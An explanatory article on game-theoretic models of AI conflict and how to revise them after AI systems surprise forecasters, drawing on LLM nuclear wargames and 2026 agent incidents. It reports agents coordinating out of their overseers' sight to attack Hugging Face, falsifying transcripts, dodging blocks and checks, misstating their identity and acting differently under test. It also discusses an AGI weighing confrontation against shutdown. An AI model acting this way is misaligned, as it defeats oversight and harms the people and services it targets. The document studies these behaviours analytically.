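# Revising strategic models of AI conflict after an AI system behaves unexpectedly

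## What strategic models of AI conflict assume

A strategic model is a game or simulation that predicts what several actors will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. Political scientists and economists have used such models for decades to study war and bargaining. Researchers now apply them to conflict involving artificial intelligence (AI), whether between people and an AI system or between systems that act for rival owners. Every model includes only a limited set of possible agents, each with certain values, options and decision rules, and this set is called the model's assumed design space. When a real AI system does something that no agent in the set would do, the forecast is about the wrong agents, and its users have to work out which assumption failed.

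### A game between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) presents one of the simplest strategic models of AI conflict. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals differ from those of its makers. AGI here means AI systems that are at least as capable as people and can carry out long plans of their own. The two players, "humans" and "AIs", each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack the other side or ignore it, meaning leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower or destroy the other side, which for humans includes switching an AI system off or retraining it to pursue other goals.

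A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for an actor. In the table, the humans' payoff comes first and the AIs' second. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If the AIs ignore, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the same holds for the AIs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no actor gains by changing only its own. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium here, even though both sides would do better under mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The analyst forecasts conflict by finding the equilibrium and expecting the players to end up there.

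With the same players, options and reasoning, changing one payoff can turn a forecast of certain conflict into one of peace, provided each side trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, because the gains from trade would then make lasting peace worth more to both sides than victory. If, for illustration, those gains raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3,000 to 6,000, a player who expects restraint gets 6,000 by ignoring the other side and 5,000 by attacking, so peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, since a player who expects an attack still does better to attack. If q is the probability that the other side will hold back, ignoring is worth 6,000q and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice only when q is above one half.

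Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. Salib and Goldstein also consider a weaker reform, which would give AIs only a right not to be switched off. They argue that whether it leaves room for a peaceful equilibrium depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about the initial payoffs.

The same dependence appears in a quite different model. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AGI that earns a reward r in every period and faces a probability p of shutdown in each. It can permanently remove that threat at a one-off cost C. The AGI values a reward one period away at γ times a reward now, where γ is below 1. Confronting the humans at once is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ), and cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Saklakov argues that if confrontation is worth at least as much as cooperation, no stable peaceful equilibrium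 exists, given that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. With p at 1% and γ at 0.99, confrontation is worth 99r − C and cooperation about 50r, so the AGI fights unless C exceeds roughly 49 periods of reward. If γ is 0.9 instead, the values are 9r − C and about 9.2r, so this less patient AGI would not fight even if C were zero. Saklakov concedes that when the two values are close, it would be very hard to tell which is larger in a real system.

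### Why rational agents would fight at all

Mutual attack leaves both players with less than they could have had, which raises the question of why intelligent agents would let it happen. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) base their answer on the political scientist James Fearon's work on human wars. They call a conflict costly when there is another outcome that every agent involved would prefer. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is on that frontier if no agent can gain without another losing. Under this definition, agents that fish a shared lake until the stock collapses are in conflict, even though none of them has attacked another.

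One standard explanation of conflict is private information. An agent often knows more than its opponent about its own strength or willingness to fight, and it may have reason to hide this, for instance because disclosure would expose a weakness. The opponent then has to guess. A country may think its neighbour is likely enough to back down that the gamble is worth taking, and end up at war when the neighbour doesn't. If each side could learn exactly how willing the other was to fight, peaceful equilibria would become possible.

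The other standard explanation is that neither side can commit to keeping a settlement, even though both may want one. This is the problem in the prisoner's dilemma above. Shifts in power cause the same problem. A country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger may attack now, because the neighbour cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both explanations are especially likely to apply to AGI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

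Clifton and colleagues add miscoordination, in which peaceful equilibria exist but each side commits in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible. They also describe agents for whom conflict is no real loss. A spiteful agent values its opponent's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish for ever than accept any settlement but its favourite. They think the pure forms are unlikely, but milder forms still matter because they shrink the range of settlements that an agent prefers to fighting.

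AI systems might avoid some of these problems. An AGI could reveal its intentions by letting its counterpart inspect a copy of it, which no government can do. Clifton and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can prove their intentions this way.

They believe their list of causes is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases, but this claim covers only agents that maximise expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities). The list leaves out an agent that escalates because it misread a message, or because training left it with a habit that serves none of its goals. This limit is reasonable in a theory of ideal AGI, but it is a considerable gap for an analyst who has to forecast how an existing AI system will behave.

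### A client, an opponent and two types

Strategic models represent private information using types. A type is one kind of agent in the assumed design space, described by how it chooses in each situation. The modeller does not know which type the opponent is, so they assign each one a probability.

Suppose a client is in a long-running dispute with an opponent that has handed its decisions to an AI system. In each round, the client can settle, which is worth 0.4, or stand firm. Standing firm is worth 1 if the opponent does not escalate and −1 if it escalates, meaning it moves to a more damaging level of conflict. If p is the chance of escalation, the expected value of standing firm is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is below 30%.

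The model allows two types of opponent. It uses a fixed chance of escalating in place of the opponents' own payoffs.

| Opponent | Prior | Chance of escalation | Value of standing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 80% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Opportunist | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Type unknown | – | 16% | 0.68 |

A client that knew it faced an opportunist would settle, because settling is worth 0.4 and standing firm against an opportunist is worth 0.2. But the client does not know which type it faces. It has only the prior, the probability of each type before taking the evidence into account. The overall chance of escalation is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 16%. Standing firm is then worth 0.68, so it is the better choice in the model.

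After each round, the client uses Bayesian updating to revise the odds that the opponent is an opportunist. This means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. An opportunist escalates four times as often as a restrained opponent, so an escalation has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the opportunist. The odds of an opportunist start at 1 to 4. One escalation makes them even, which gives a posterior (the probability after updating) of 50%. The forecast chance of escalation in the next round rises to 25% and the value of standing firm falls to 0.5, which is still enough to justify it. A second escalation raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the forecast to 34%. The value of standing firm falls to 0.32, so the client should now settle. A quiet round lowers the odds, but less sharply, because opportunists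 also stay quiet 60% of the time.

### What the models take for granted about AI agents

Both games depend on assumptions about the agents. Modellers seldom state these assumptions because, for firms and governments, they are familiar and often close enough to the truth.

The models assume that preferences are fixed. The opponent in the client's dispute remains either restrained or opportunist throughout, and the payoffs in the game between humans and AIs do not change while the players deliberate. But an AI system's preferences can change faster than a government's, since its developer may retrain it between rounds. Clifton and colleagues mention that two AGIs could commit to a treaty by building a successor system whose goal is to follow it. The system carrying out the treaty would then have different payoffs from the AGIs that agreed to it.

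Modellers also usually assume that each agent is self-interested and cares about the other's payoff only as a means of raising its own. Agents that are spiteful or care about others violate this assumption. Saklakov models an aligned AGI, one whose objectives penalise harm to humans, by making the cost C enormous. The formula still works in that case, but it doesn't help with a system that cares about people only somewhat, or only in some circumstances.

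A less obvious assumption is that the two sides choose independently. In the table of payoffs, each side takes the other's choice as given and picks its own best reply. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often meet opponents very like themselves, such as two assistants that run on the same underlying model. Some decision theorists hold that an agent in that position should take into account that its near-copy will probably make the same choice. In the original payoffs, mutual ignoring is worth 3,000. If the two sides make the same choice with probability c, ignoring is worth 3,000c and attacking is worth 1,000c + 5,000(1 − c). Ignoring is then the better choice once c exceeds about 71%, even though the game's only equilibrium is mutual attack. Whether such reasoning is sound remains in dispute, but a forecaster needs to know only whether the system in question reasons that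 way. Salib and Goldstein treat copies of an AGI as a single player. They argue that this may not be a simplification at all if the copies share their goals and can coordinate, though they leave open how to tell one AI system from another.

The analyst must also have a complete list of the players' possible moves. Salib and Goldstein follow the usual practice of deriving these moves from the technology and institutions available to the players, so a new capability or legal channel adds a move. The analyst cannot tell from the calculation that a move is missing.

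Finally, these models assume that behaviour in one context, such as a test or an earlier round, is a guide to behaviour in another. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises the version of this assumption found in AI development, where engineers train and test systems against a world that does not react. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The more it exploits a pattern in the old data, the more reason they have to change the behaviour that produced the pattern. For example, if a client always stands firm because opponents rarely escalated in the past, those opponents have a reason to start escalating.

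Their argument is mainly theoretical, but an experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how much a change of partner can matter. Pairs of AI models drove in simulated scenes where an emergency vehicle needed a clear path. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After further training, one model followed the American convention of yielding to the right and the other followed the Indian convention of yielding to the left. Either convention works well among drivers who share it, but this mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations.

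### Ten rounds with a deadline

The client's dispute now enters a new phase in which every round has a deadline. Over ten of these rounds, the opponent escalates eight times. The model's forecast of 16% implied one or two escalations, and even an opponent known to be an opportunist would have averaged four. A client who stood firm in all ten rounds ends with −6, whereas settling each time would have brought 4. Because the model assumes that neither type escalates more than 40% of the time, no shift of probability between the types can produce a forecast near the observed 80%.

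If the record is accurate and the unexpected behavior was not due to chance, the client's model is misspecified, meaning that the true process is not among the possibilities it includes. A real agent can fall outside the assumed design space in four ways.

The mildest way a model can be wrong is for a parameter to fall outside the range it assumes. For example, a model may correctly include opportunists but allow them to escalate at most 40% of the time, when they actually do so 80% of the time. Salib and Goldstein restrict their game to AI systems of moderate power, which are too strong for humans to control reliably but too weak to be sure of overpowering humanity. A system above that range might risk nothing by attacking, and the payoffs in the table would no longer describe its position.

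When a model is missing a type, changing its existing numbers cannot fix it, because the agent follows a rule that the model doesn't include. For example, an opponent that shows restraint when it has time but escalates almost every time a deadline is near fits neither the restrained type nor the opportunist type, whatever fixed percentage the model assigns to each. A model that contains only self-interested types would likewise be missing a type if the agent were spiteful.

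A model has a missing action when its list of moves leaves out something a player can do. Suppose the AI system can lodge a formal protest that stops the clock, and the client's records count every protest as an escalation. The eight events then include protests, which the model does not list as a move, and the payoff of −1 may also be wrong for them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) raises this kind of objection to a human–AGI game in which the only options are to attack and to surrender. It argues that such a game neglects the chance that humans could show a developing AI system that they are willing to cooperate. Its other objection is about structure: a game with one turn per player is too simple for the relationship between humans and AGI.

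A model has the wrong structure if it misdescribes who the actors are, in what order they move, what each of them knows, or whether their choices are linked. Suppose the ten rounds ran in parallel against ten opponents that all relied on the same AI system with the same instructions. One feature of that system could have produced all eight escalations. The client would be multiplying likelihood ratios as though it had ten separate pieces of evidence, when it had something closer to one.

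The boundaries between these categories depend partly on how the modeller first defined the types. If the chance of escalation had depended on time pressure from the start, the deadline-sensitive opponent would be represented by an extreme parameter value rather than a new type. The choice of repair still has practical consequences. A client who raises the opportunist's rate to 80% will conclude from the ten rounds that it almost certainly faces an opportunist, and will settle for 0.4 in every later round, whether or not there is a deadline. A client who adds a type that escalates only under deadlines will settle when there is one and otherwise stand firm. Standing firm is worth 0.8 a round if the opponent is restrained when there is no deadline.

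## Surprising behaviour on record and how to check that it is real

In a study published in February 2026, a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) played a simulated nuclear crisis much like an opponent that holds back until a deadline is near. A second wargame and two real incidents from the same year also involved behaviour that a strategic model with fixed, independent types would miss. In each case, part of the surprise may come from the rules, the wording of the instructions or the way someone counted. An analyst should check these possibilities before changing a strategic model.

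### A nuclear crisis played by three language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, pitted three language models against one another in two-player games, with each player leading a fictional nuclear power. The models were GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, so one has the better nuclear arsenal and the other has larger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns.

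Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal (the move it announced) and an action (the move it made). The two could differ, and the opponent saw them only after the turn ended.

The models picked their moves from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave every option a value, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions was 0, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher-valued move generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a side that got five points ahead won outright.

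Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. Each of the other twelve had an announced deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whichever model held more territory at that point won. Payne calls GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" because it played so differently in the two sets.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest move in each game | 175 | 900 |
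| Average move | 78 | 200 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 17% | 100% |

A move of 175 means deploying tactical nuclear weapons near the front. The median of 900 lies between a threat to destroy major cities (850) and a final warning before a strategic strike (950). The other two models hardly changed in the deadline games. Claude's average move rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

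Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then acted with restraint, even while losing ground. Its rivals came to rely on this. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game. In a 20-turn game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack on the same turn that GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini noted that such false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

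The rivals had described GPT-5.2's past behaviour correctly but mistakenly treated it as a fixed trait, just as the client's model treats its opponent as either restrained or opportunist throughout.

Claude's honesty also varied with how high its moves were on the ladder. Below 200, its moves matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and above 500 in 60%. Opponents could see the signals and actions of the last five turns and a longer record of major betrayals, but Payne found that they did not adapt. A strategic model that gives each opponent a single level of honesty would also fail to account for this variation.

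The models never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options, which had values below zero and ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The most conciliatory move they made was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in 6.9% of their moves. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

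### How much of this came from the rules

Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. He acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the rest of the story. Two of the four deadline scenarios were also far more extreme than the open-ended ones, which dealt with alliances and a changing balance of power. In one, the instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the other, the government faced violent overthrow and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may therefore have reacted to the prospect of destruction rather than to the deadline.

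One deadline scenario, a 15-turn competition for mineral deposits, helps to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Defeat in it meant economic and technological decline but not annihilation. GPT-5.2's highest moves were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. This suggests that a deadline with everything at stake is enough to produce some of the change, and that the more extreme stories added to it. Payne also mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. This is close to the comparison an analyst would need, but he gives no figures for it, and the scenario is not among those he lists for the nine open-ended games.

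The win rates are also hard to compare because GPT-5.2 faced a different mix of opponents in the two sets. It played Claude three times in each set, but it played Gemini once without a deadline and five times with one. Gemini was the weakest player overall, so easier opponents may explain some of the improvement. But GPT-5.2 also improved against Claude alone, losing all three games without a deadline and winning all three with one. If those three wins had been distributed at random among the six games, the chance of all three falling in the deadline games would have been 1 in 20.

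The figures for nuclear escalation are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended appearances (its game against itself counts as two) and in all eight with a deadline. If those nine results were distributed at random over the 14 appearances, this split would occur about once in 330 times. The calculation assumes that the appearances are independent, which is not entirely true, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. Even so, the wording of the scenarios is a more convincing alternative explanation than chance.

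GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its chosen move with a more extreme one. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Any nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with a move up to three rungs higher, and only the affected side knew that this was an accident. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

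Payne loses this distinction in several footnotes, where he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. His main example of its deception ends with a turn on which it signalled 725 and the recorded action was 1,000. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, and the accident rule raised it to 1,000. The evidence supports adding a type that escalates sharply near a deadline but stops short of all-out war. An analyst working only from the list of moves might instead add a type that secretly plans all-out war as the deadline approaches.

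The absence of concessions may also be partly due to the rules. A player that conceded usually lost territory to any opponent that didn't, and the rules as Payne describes them gave it little in return. Several scenarios also included warnings that a player that backed down would lose its allies or invite new challenges. A model that was trying to win therefore had little reason to concede. The result is good evidence of how these models play this game, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse a compromise that left them better off.

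However, the rules did not force the players to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125), even though one side was slowly losing territory.

### What the 95% counts

The study's most widely quoted result is that 95% of the games went nuclear. Payne uses this figure for two different events. In his overview of the results, 95% of games involved mutual nuclear signalling, with both sides reaching at least 125 on the ladder. In his later discussion of the nuclear taboo, tactical nuclear use, which he marks as 450 or above, occurred in 95% of games. Both statements can be true, since 95% of 21 games is about 20. The one game without tactical use must be the quiet one that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary for a general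 audience, Payne also writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games, so people who quote the 95% as tactical nuclear use are repeating his own claim.

The 95% figure is the share of games in which either side crossed the threshold on at least one turn, not how often a model chooses nuclear weapons. Claude reached 450 or above in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

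The 95% figure may also count some threats as tactical nuclear use. Payne's label suggests that he counted every move of 450 or above, but two of the rungs above 450 are threats (the threat to destroy cities at 850 and the final warning at 950). If so, a player that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used tactical weapons. Payne reports that strategic threats occurred three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The 95% could still be right, because those games may have included an actual strike later. Payne has put the full results online, so anyone who wants to rely on the figure can check it against the individual moves.

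The reported rate at which opponents de-escalated also differs between versions of the study. The paper reports that opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere signalling, and after 18% of actions at the tactical threshold. An appendix gives the second figure as 14% (4 of 28 cases). The public summary gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use. All of these figures are low, so the discrepancies don't affect the broad finding that nuclear threats rarely worked. But the choice of figure would noticeably change the probability an analyst used in a strategic model.

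### A wargame that escalated only with an objective

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their wargame to escalate. Payne's tournament had escalated, and Rivera and colleagues had reported earlier, in 2024, that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios.

League and Dawson had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis ended in nuclear use.

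The peaceful games were peaceful in the sense that the states did not go to war, which is why League and Dawson report a lack of escalation. The first version would still have counted as nuclear signalling in Payne's tournament, because a nuclear demonstration is worth 250 on his ladder.

One proposed explanation for AI escalation in wargames is that it comes from the objectives of the game, not the disposition of the model. Its proponents quote an earlier essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who instead point to the text that language models learn from. Panda and Reddie describe this text as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies", with comparatively little reasoning about de-escalation.

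League and Dawson saw a large difference in escalation when the objective changed. If the same model played throughout, their result counts against the idea that training text alone explains escalation. Payne's alliance scenario also counts against the idea that objectives alone explain it, because different models behaved differently in the same scenario. The highest move was 850 when Claude faced Gemini and 125 when GPT-5.2 faced itself.

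The two explanations can also be combined. A model may have learned many examples of coercion from its training text but use them only when it cannot achieve an aim by agreement. Payne also suggests that rewarding GPT-5.2 during training for answers that human raters preferred gave it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

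League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot decide between their explanation and Panda and Reddie's from three cases with a few runs each. They also note that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, with no specified goals at first and no menu of moves, and that they do not know which difference mattered. Their third game suggests that free-form moves do not prevent nuclear use once a player has an objective. Nobody in this exchange has tried the remaining combination, a menu of moves with no objective or stakes. If models escalated there too, the menu would be a likely cause.

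How an analyst should revise a strategic model depends on whether an AI system's tendency to escalate comes mainly from its objective or its training. If the objective matters most, the client should find out what instructions its opponent has given the system, because a change of instructions could suddenly make a restrained opponent dangerous. If training matters most, the tendency would follow the model from one owner to the next, so the client could learn about its opponent by watching other users of the same model.

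### Whether agents act independently

The client treats each of its ten rounds as separate evidence, which would be wrong if the systems it faced were in contact with one another. Such contact occurred on a large scale in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

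Those 700 agents passed on ideas, assigned one another work and joined an effort already under way, so counting them as 700 independent decisions to attack would be a serious misreading of the evidence.

METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and worked from records the company supplied, which left out a small part of the activity. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says any important removals are marked. These limits cast little doubt on the central finding, because METR had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents it was investigating.

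Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters report of another such case, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a wiki to exchange answers during a timed test.

The evidence from China suggests the opposite. The Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers who track AI agents online, studied a group of agents on a cloud platform run by the technology company Tencent. The agents were trying to get information from the map service Amap, such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. When Amap blocked their requests, they tried various ways around the block. According to an October 2026 column in Mint, the researchers found no evidence that the agents had coordinated in real time. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that Tencent's own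 review found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent said the agents were part of an evaluation of models made by others.

This evidence is weaker than METR's because the researchers were working from outside. They recorded 2,818 attempts to reach the map data but could not tell whether any agent had read a result or finished its task. They might also have missed a private channel between the agents. Tencent also has an interest in playing the incident down.

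Agents that never communicated may still have behaved alike because they shared a model or instructions, as in the earlier example of ten opponents that all rely on one AI system. An analyst should therefore check what the agents had in common as well as whether they could exchange messages.

### A checklist for the client's ten rounds

The client has recorded eight escalations in ten rounds with deadlines, against a forecast of one or two. It should make six checks before it revises its strategic model. The first two need only records, while the others need access to the opponent's AI system or to a copy of the same AI model with similar instructions.

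1. **Look for artefacts of the rules.** The client should find out how each escalation entered the record. Suppose its log shows an escalation whenever no reply arrives before the deadline, and five of the eight entries are really missed replies. If the opponent had decided not to escalate in those five rounds, the true record is three escalations and seven quiet rounds. The probability of an opportunist is then about 48% and the forecast chance of escalation about 25%. Standing firm is worth 0.51, so the client can keep both its model and its policy. If a missed reply tells the client nothing about what the opponent would have done, it should drop those rounds, which leaves three escalations in five. The probability of an opportunist rises to about 88%, standing firm is worth only 0.27, and the client should settle. So it matters what the client puts in place of a faulty entry. The client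 should also ask whether the opponent had any acceptable option. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that began to look for ways to cheat were usually ones that had received an impossible task by mistake. Nor are an agent's own records beyond doubt: METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

2. **Confirm the model version.** Behaviour may change because the opponent has switched to another model, and asking the system is not a reliable way to find out. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that several of the agents on Tencent's platform gave their model as Claude. After analysing their writing, the researchers thought this unlikely. They suspected that the agents were following instructions of the kind used in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude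 Code". The client should ask the operator for the exact version and the date of any change, and note both beside each round. Old results also need a date. By July 2026, five months after Payne published his study of GPT-5.2, OpenAI was running agents on GPT-5.6 Sol.

3. **Repeat the run.** A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one striking game may be an unusual draw. The client should present the same ten situations again with nothing changed, as many times as it takes to tell a real difference from chance. It should keep every result, including the dull ones. If it reports only the runs that escalated, it will recreate the surprise by selection.

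4. **Reword the prompt.** The client should keep the facts and incentives the same but change the phrasing, the names and the order of the information. In Payne's tournament, a useful test would be to remove the sentence about considering all options and leave the 20-turn deadline in place. In the client's dispute, the notice sent to the opponent might say "final deadline" in some runs and give only a date in others. If the escalations disappear with the phrase, the client has found a sensitivity to wording. It should not yet add a type that escalates under all deadlines.

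5. **Vary the action menu and the objective, one at a time.** The client could add an option to request more time. If the opponent takes it whenever a deadline is near, the earlier escalations may have been the closest thing on the list to what it was trying to do. Separately, the client could run the system with the instruction to win the dispute, with the instruction to reach an acceptable settlement, and with no stated aim. If it changes the menu and the objective together, it will be left with the same uncertainty as League and Dawson when they compared their game with Payne's.

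6. **Ask whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.** Suppose the opponent's system escalates in 80% of real rounds with a deadline, but in only 10% of trials that it recognises as trials. If it recognises three trials out of four, the client will see escalation in 27.5% of them. Standing firm then appears to be worth 0.45, slightly more than settling, when its real value is −0.6. The error could also run in the opposite direction, with a system escalating more freely because it treats the situation as a game. Agents do respond to their beliefs about a test, even when those beliefs are wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, they went to great lengths to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. The agents on Tencent's platform seem to have come across the research about them, since one used the word "fleet", which the researchers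 had coined for such groups. The client should therefore run trials with more and less obvious signs of being a test and compare both with the real rounds. If the rate of escalation changes with those signs, it should rely on the real rounds for its forecast and treat the trials as evidence about how the system behaves when it knows that someone is watching.

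## Testing whether the assumed types can explain the behaviour

Suppose the client has made all six checks and confirmed that the same version of one AI system chose to escalate in eight of ten rounds with a deadline. The client then needs to find out whether either of its two assumed types could plausibly have produced that record. Bayesian updating can't show this, because it only compares the types with each other.

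### Relative and absolute fit

An opportunist escalates four times as often as a restrained opponent and stays quiet two-thirds as often. Eight escalations and two quiet rounds therefore multiply the odds that the opponent is an opportunist by 4⁸ × (2/3)², which is about 29,000. The odds start at 1 to 4 and end at about 7,300 to 1.

| | Restrained | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of eight or more escalations in ten rounds | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.2% |
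| Posterior after eight escalations in ten | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The client is now almost certain that it faces an opportunist, yet a real opportunist would produce such a record only about once in 80 attempts. The posterior is high because a restrained type would produce it far less often, and the model includes only these two types, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%.

Relative fit is how well a type explains the record compared with the other types in the model. Absolute fit is how probable such a record would be if the type were correct. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that a posterior over types measures only relative fit. More data can improve a type's relative fit while worsening its absolute fit. After 100 rounds with 80 escalations, the posterior for the opportunist would be even closer to 100%, but the chance of an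 opportunist escalating that often would be below one in 100 trillion.

AI researchers often rely on reasoning about assumed types to control an agent that interacts with unfamiliar agents. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) found in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that earlier AI work on this method had not considered how to detect wrong types.

As Albrecht and colleagues explain, Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that a Bayesian player's predictions approach the truth if the player gives some probability to every event that can really happen. The client's model fails this condition, which covers events over an endless series of rounds as well as finite ones. Both of the model's types could produce any finite run of escalations, but they allow only long-run escalation rates of 10% and 40%. If the true rate is 80%, the client has given it a probability of zero.

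### Testing one type at a time

Counting escalations is a reasonable test of a type that always escalates with the same probability. It works less well for a type whose probabilities change with the history, such as one that escalates 10% of the time at first and 60% of the time after a threat. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a test that covers both kinds. If the client applied it to the opportunist type, it would go through these steps:

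1. After each round, the client records what the opponent did. It also draws an action at random using the opportunist's probabilities for that round (40% escalate, 60% stay quiet). These draws build up a comparison record beside the real one.
2. In the same way, the client extends a further N simulated records by one action each. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mostly used 50.
3. The client scores every record for how well it suits an opportunist. One of their score functions takes the probability that the type gave to each action, divides it by the probability of the type's likeliest action, and averages the results. For an opportunist, a quiet round scores 1 and an escalation scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The real record scores 0.73, whereas a typical opportunist's record, with four escalations, scores 0.87.
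4. The test statistic is the real record's score minus the comparison record's score, averaged over every stage of play from the first round onwards. A client with several score functions also averages over those.
5. The client calculates the same statistic for each simulated record. The results show how much it varies by chance when the type is correct. The client fits a skew-normal curve to them, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side. In the long run the statistic follows an ordinary bell curve, but early in an interaction its distribution can be very lopsided.
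6. The client works out a p-value. This is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the hypothesis is true. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy approximate it by dividing the height of the curve at the real value by its height at the peak. They reject the type if the answer is below 0.01.

This threshold is stricter than a p-value threshold of 1%. On a normal curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre, where the two-sided p-value is about 0.2%.

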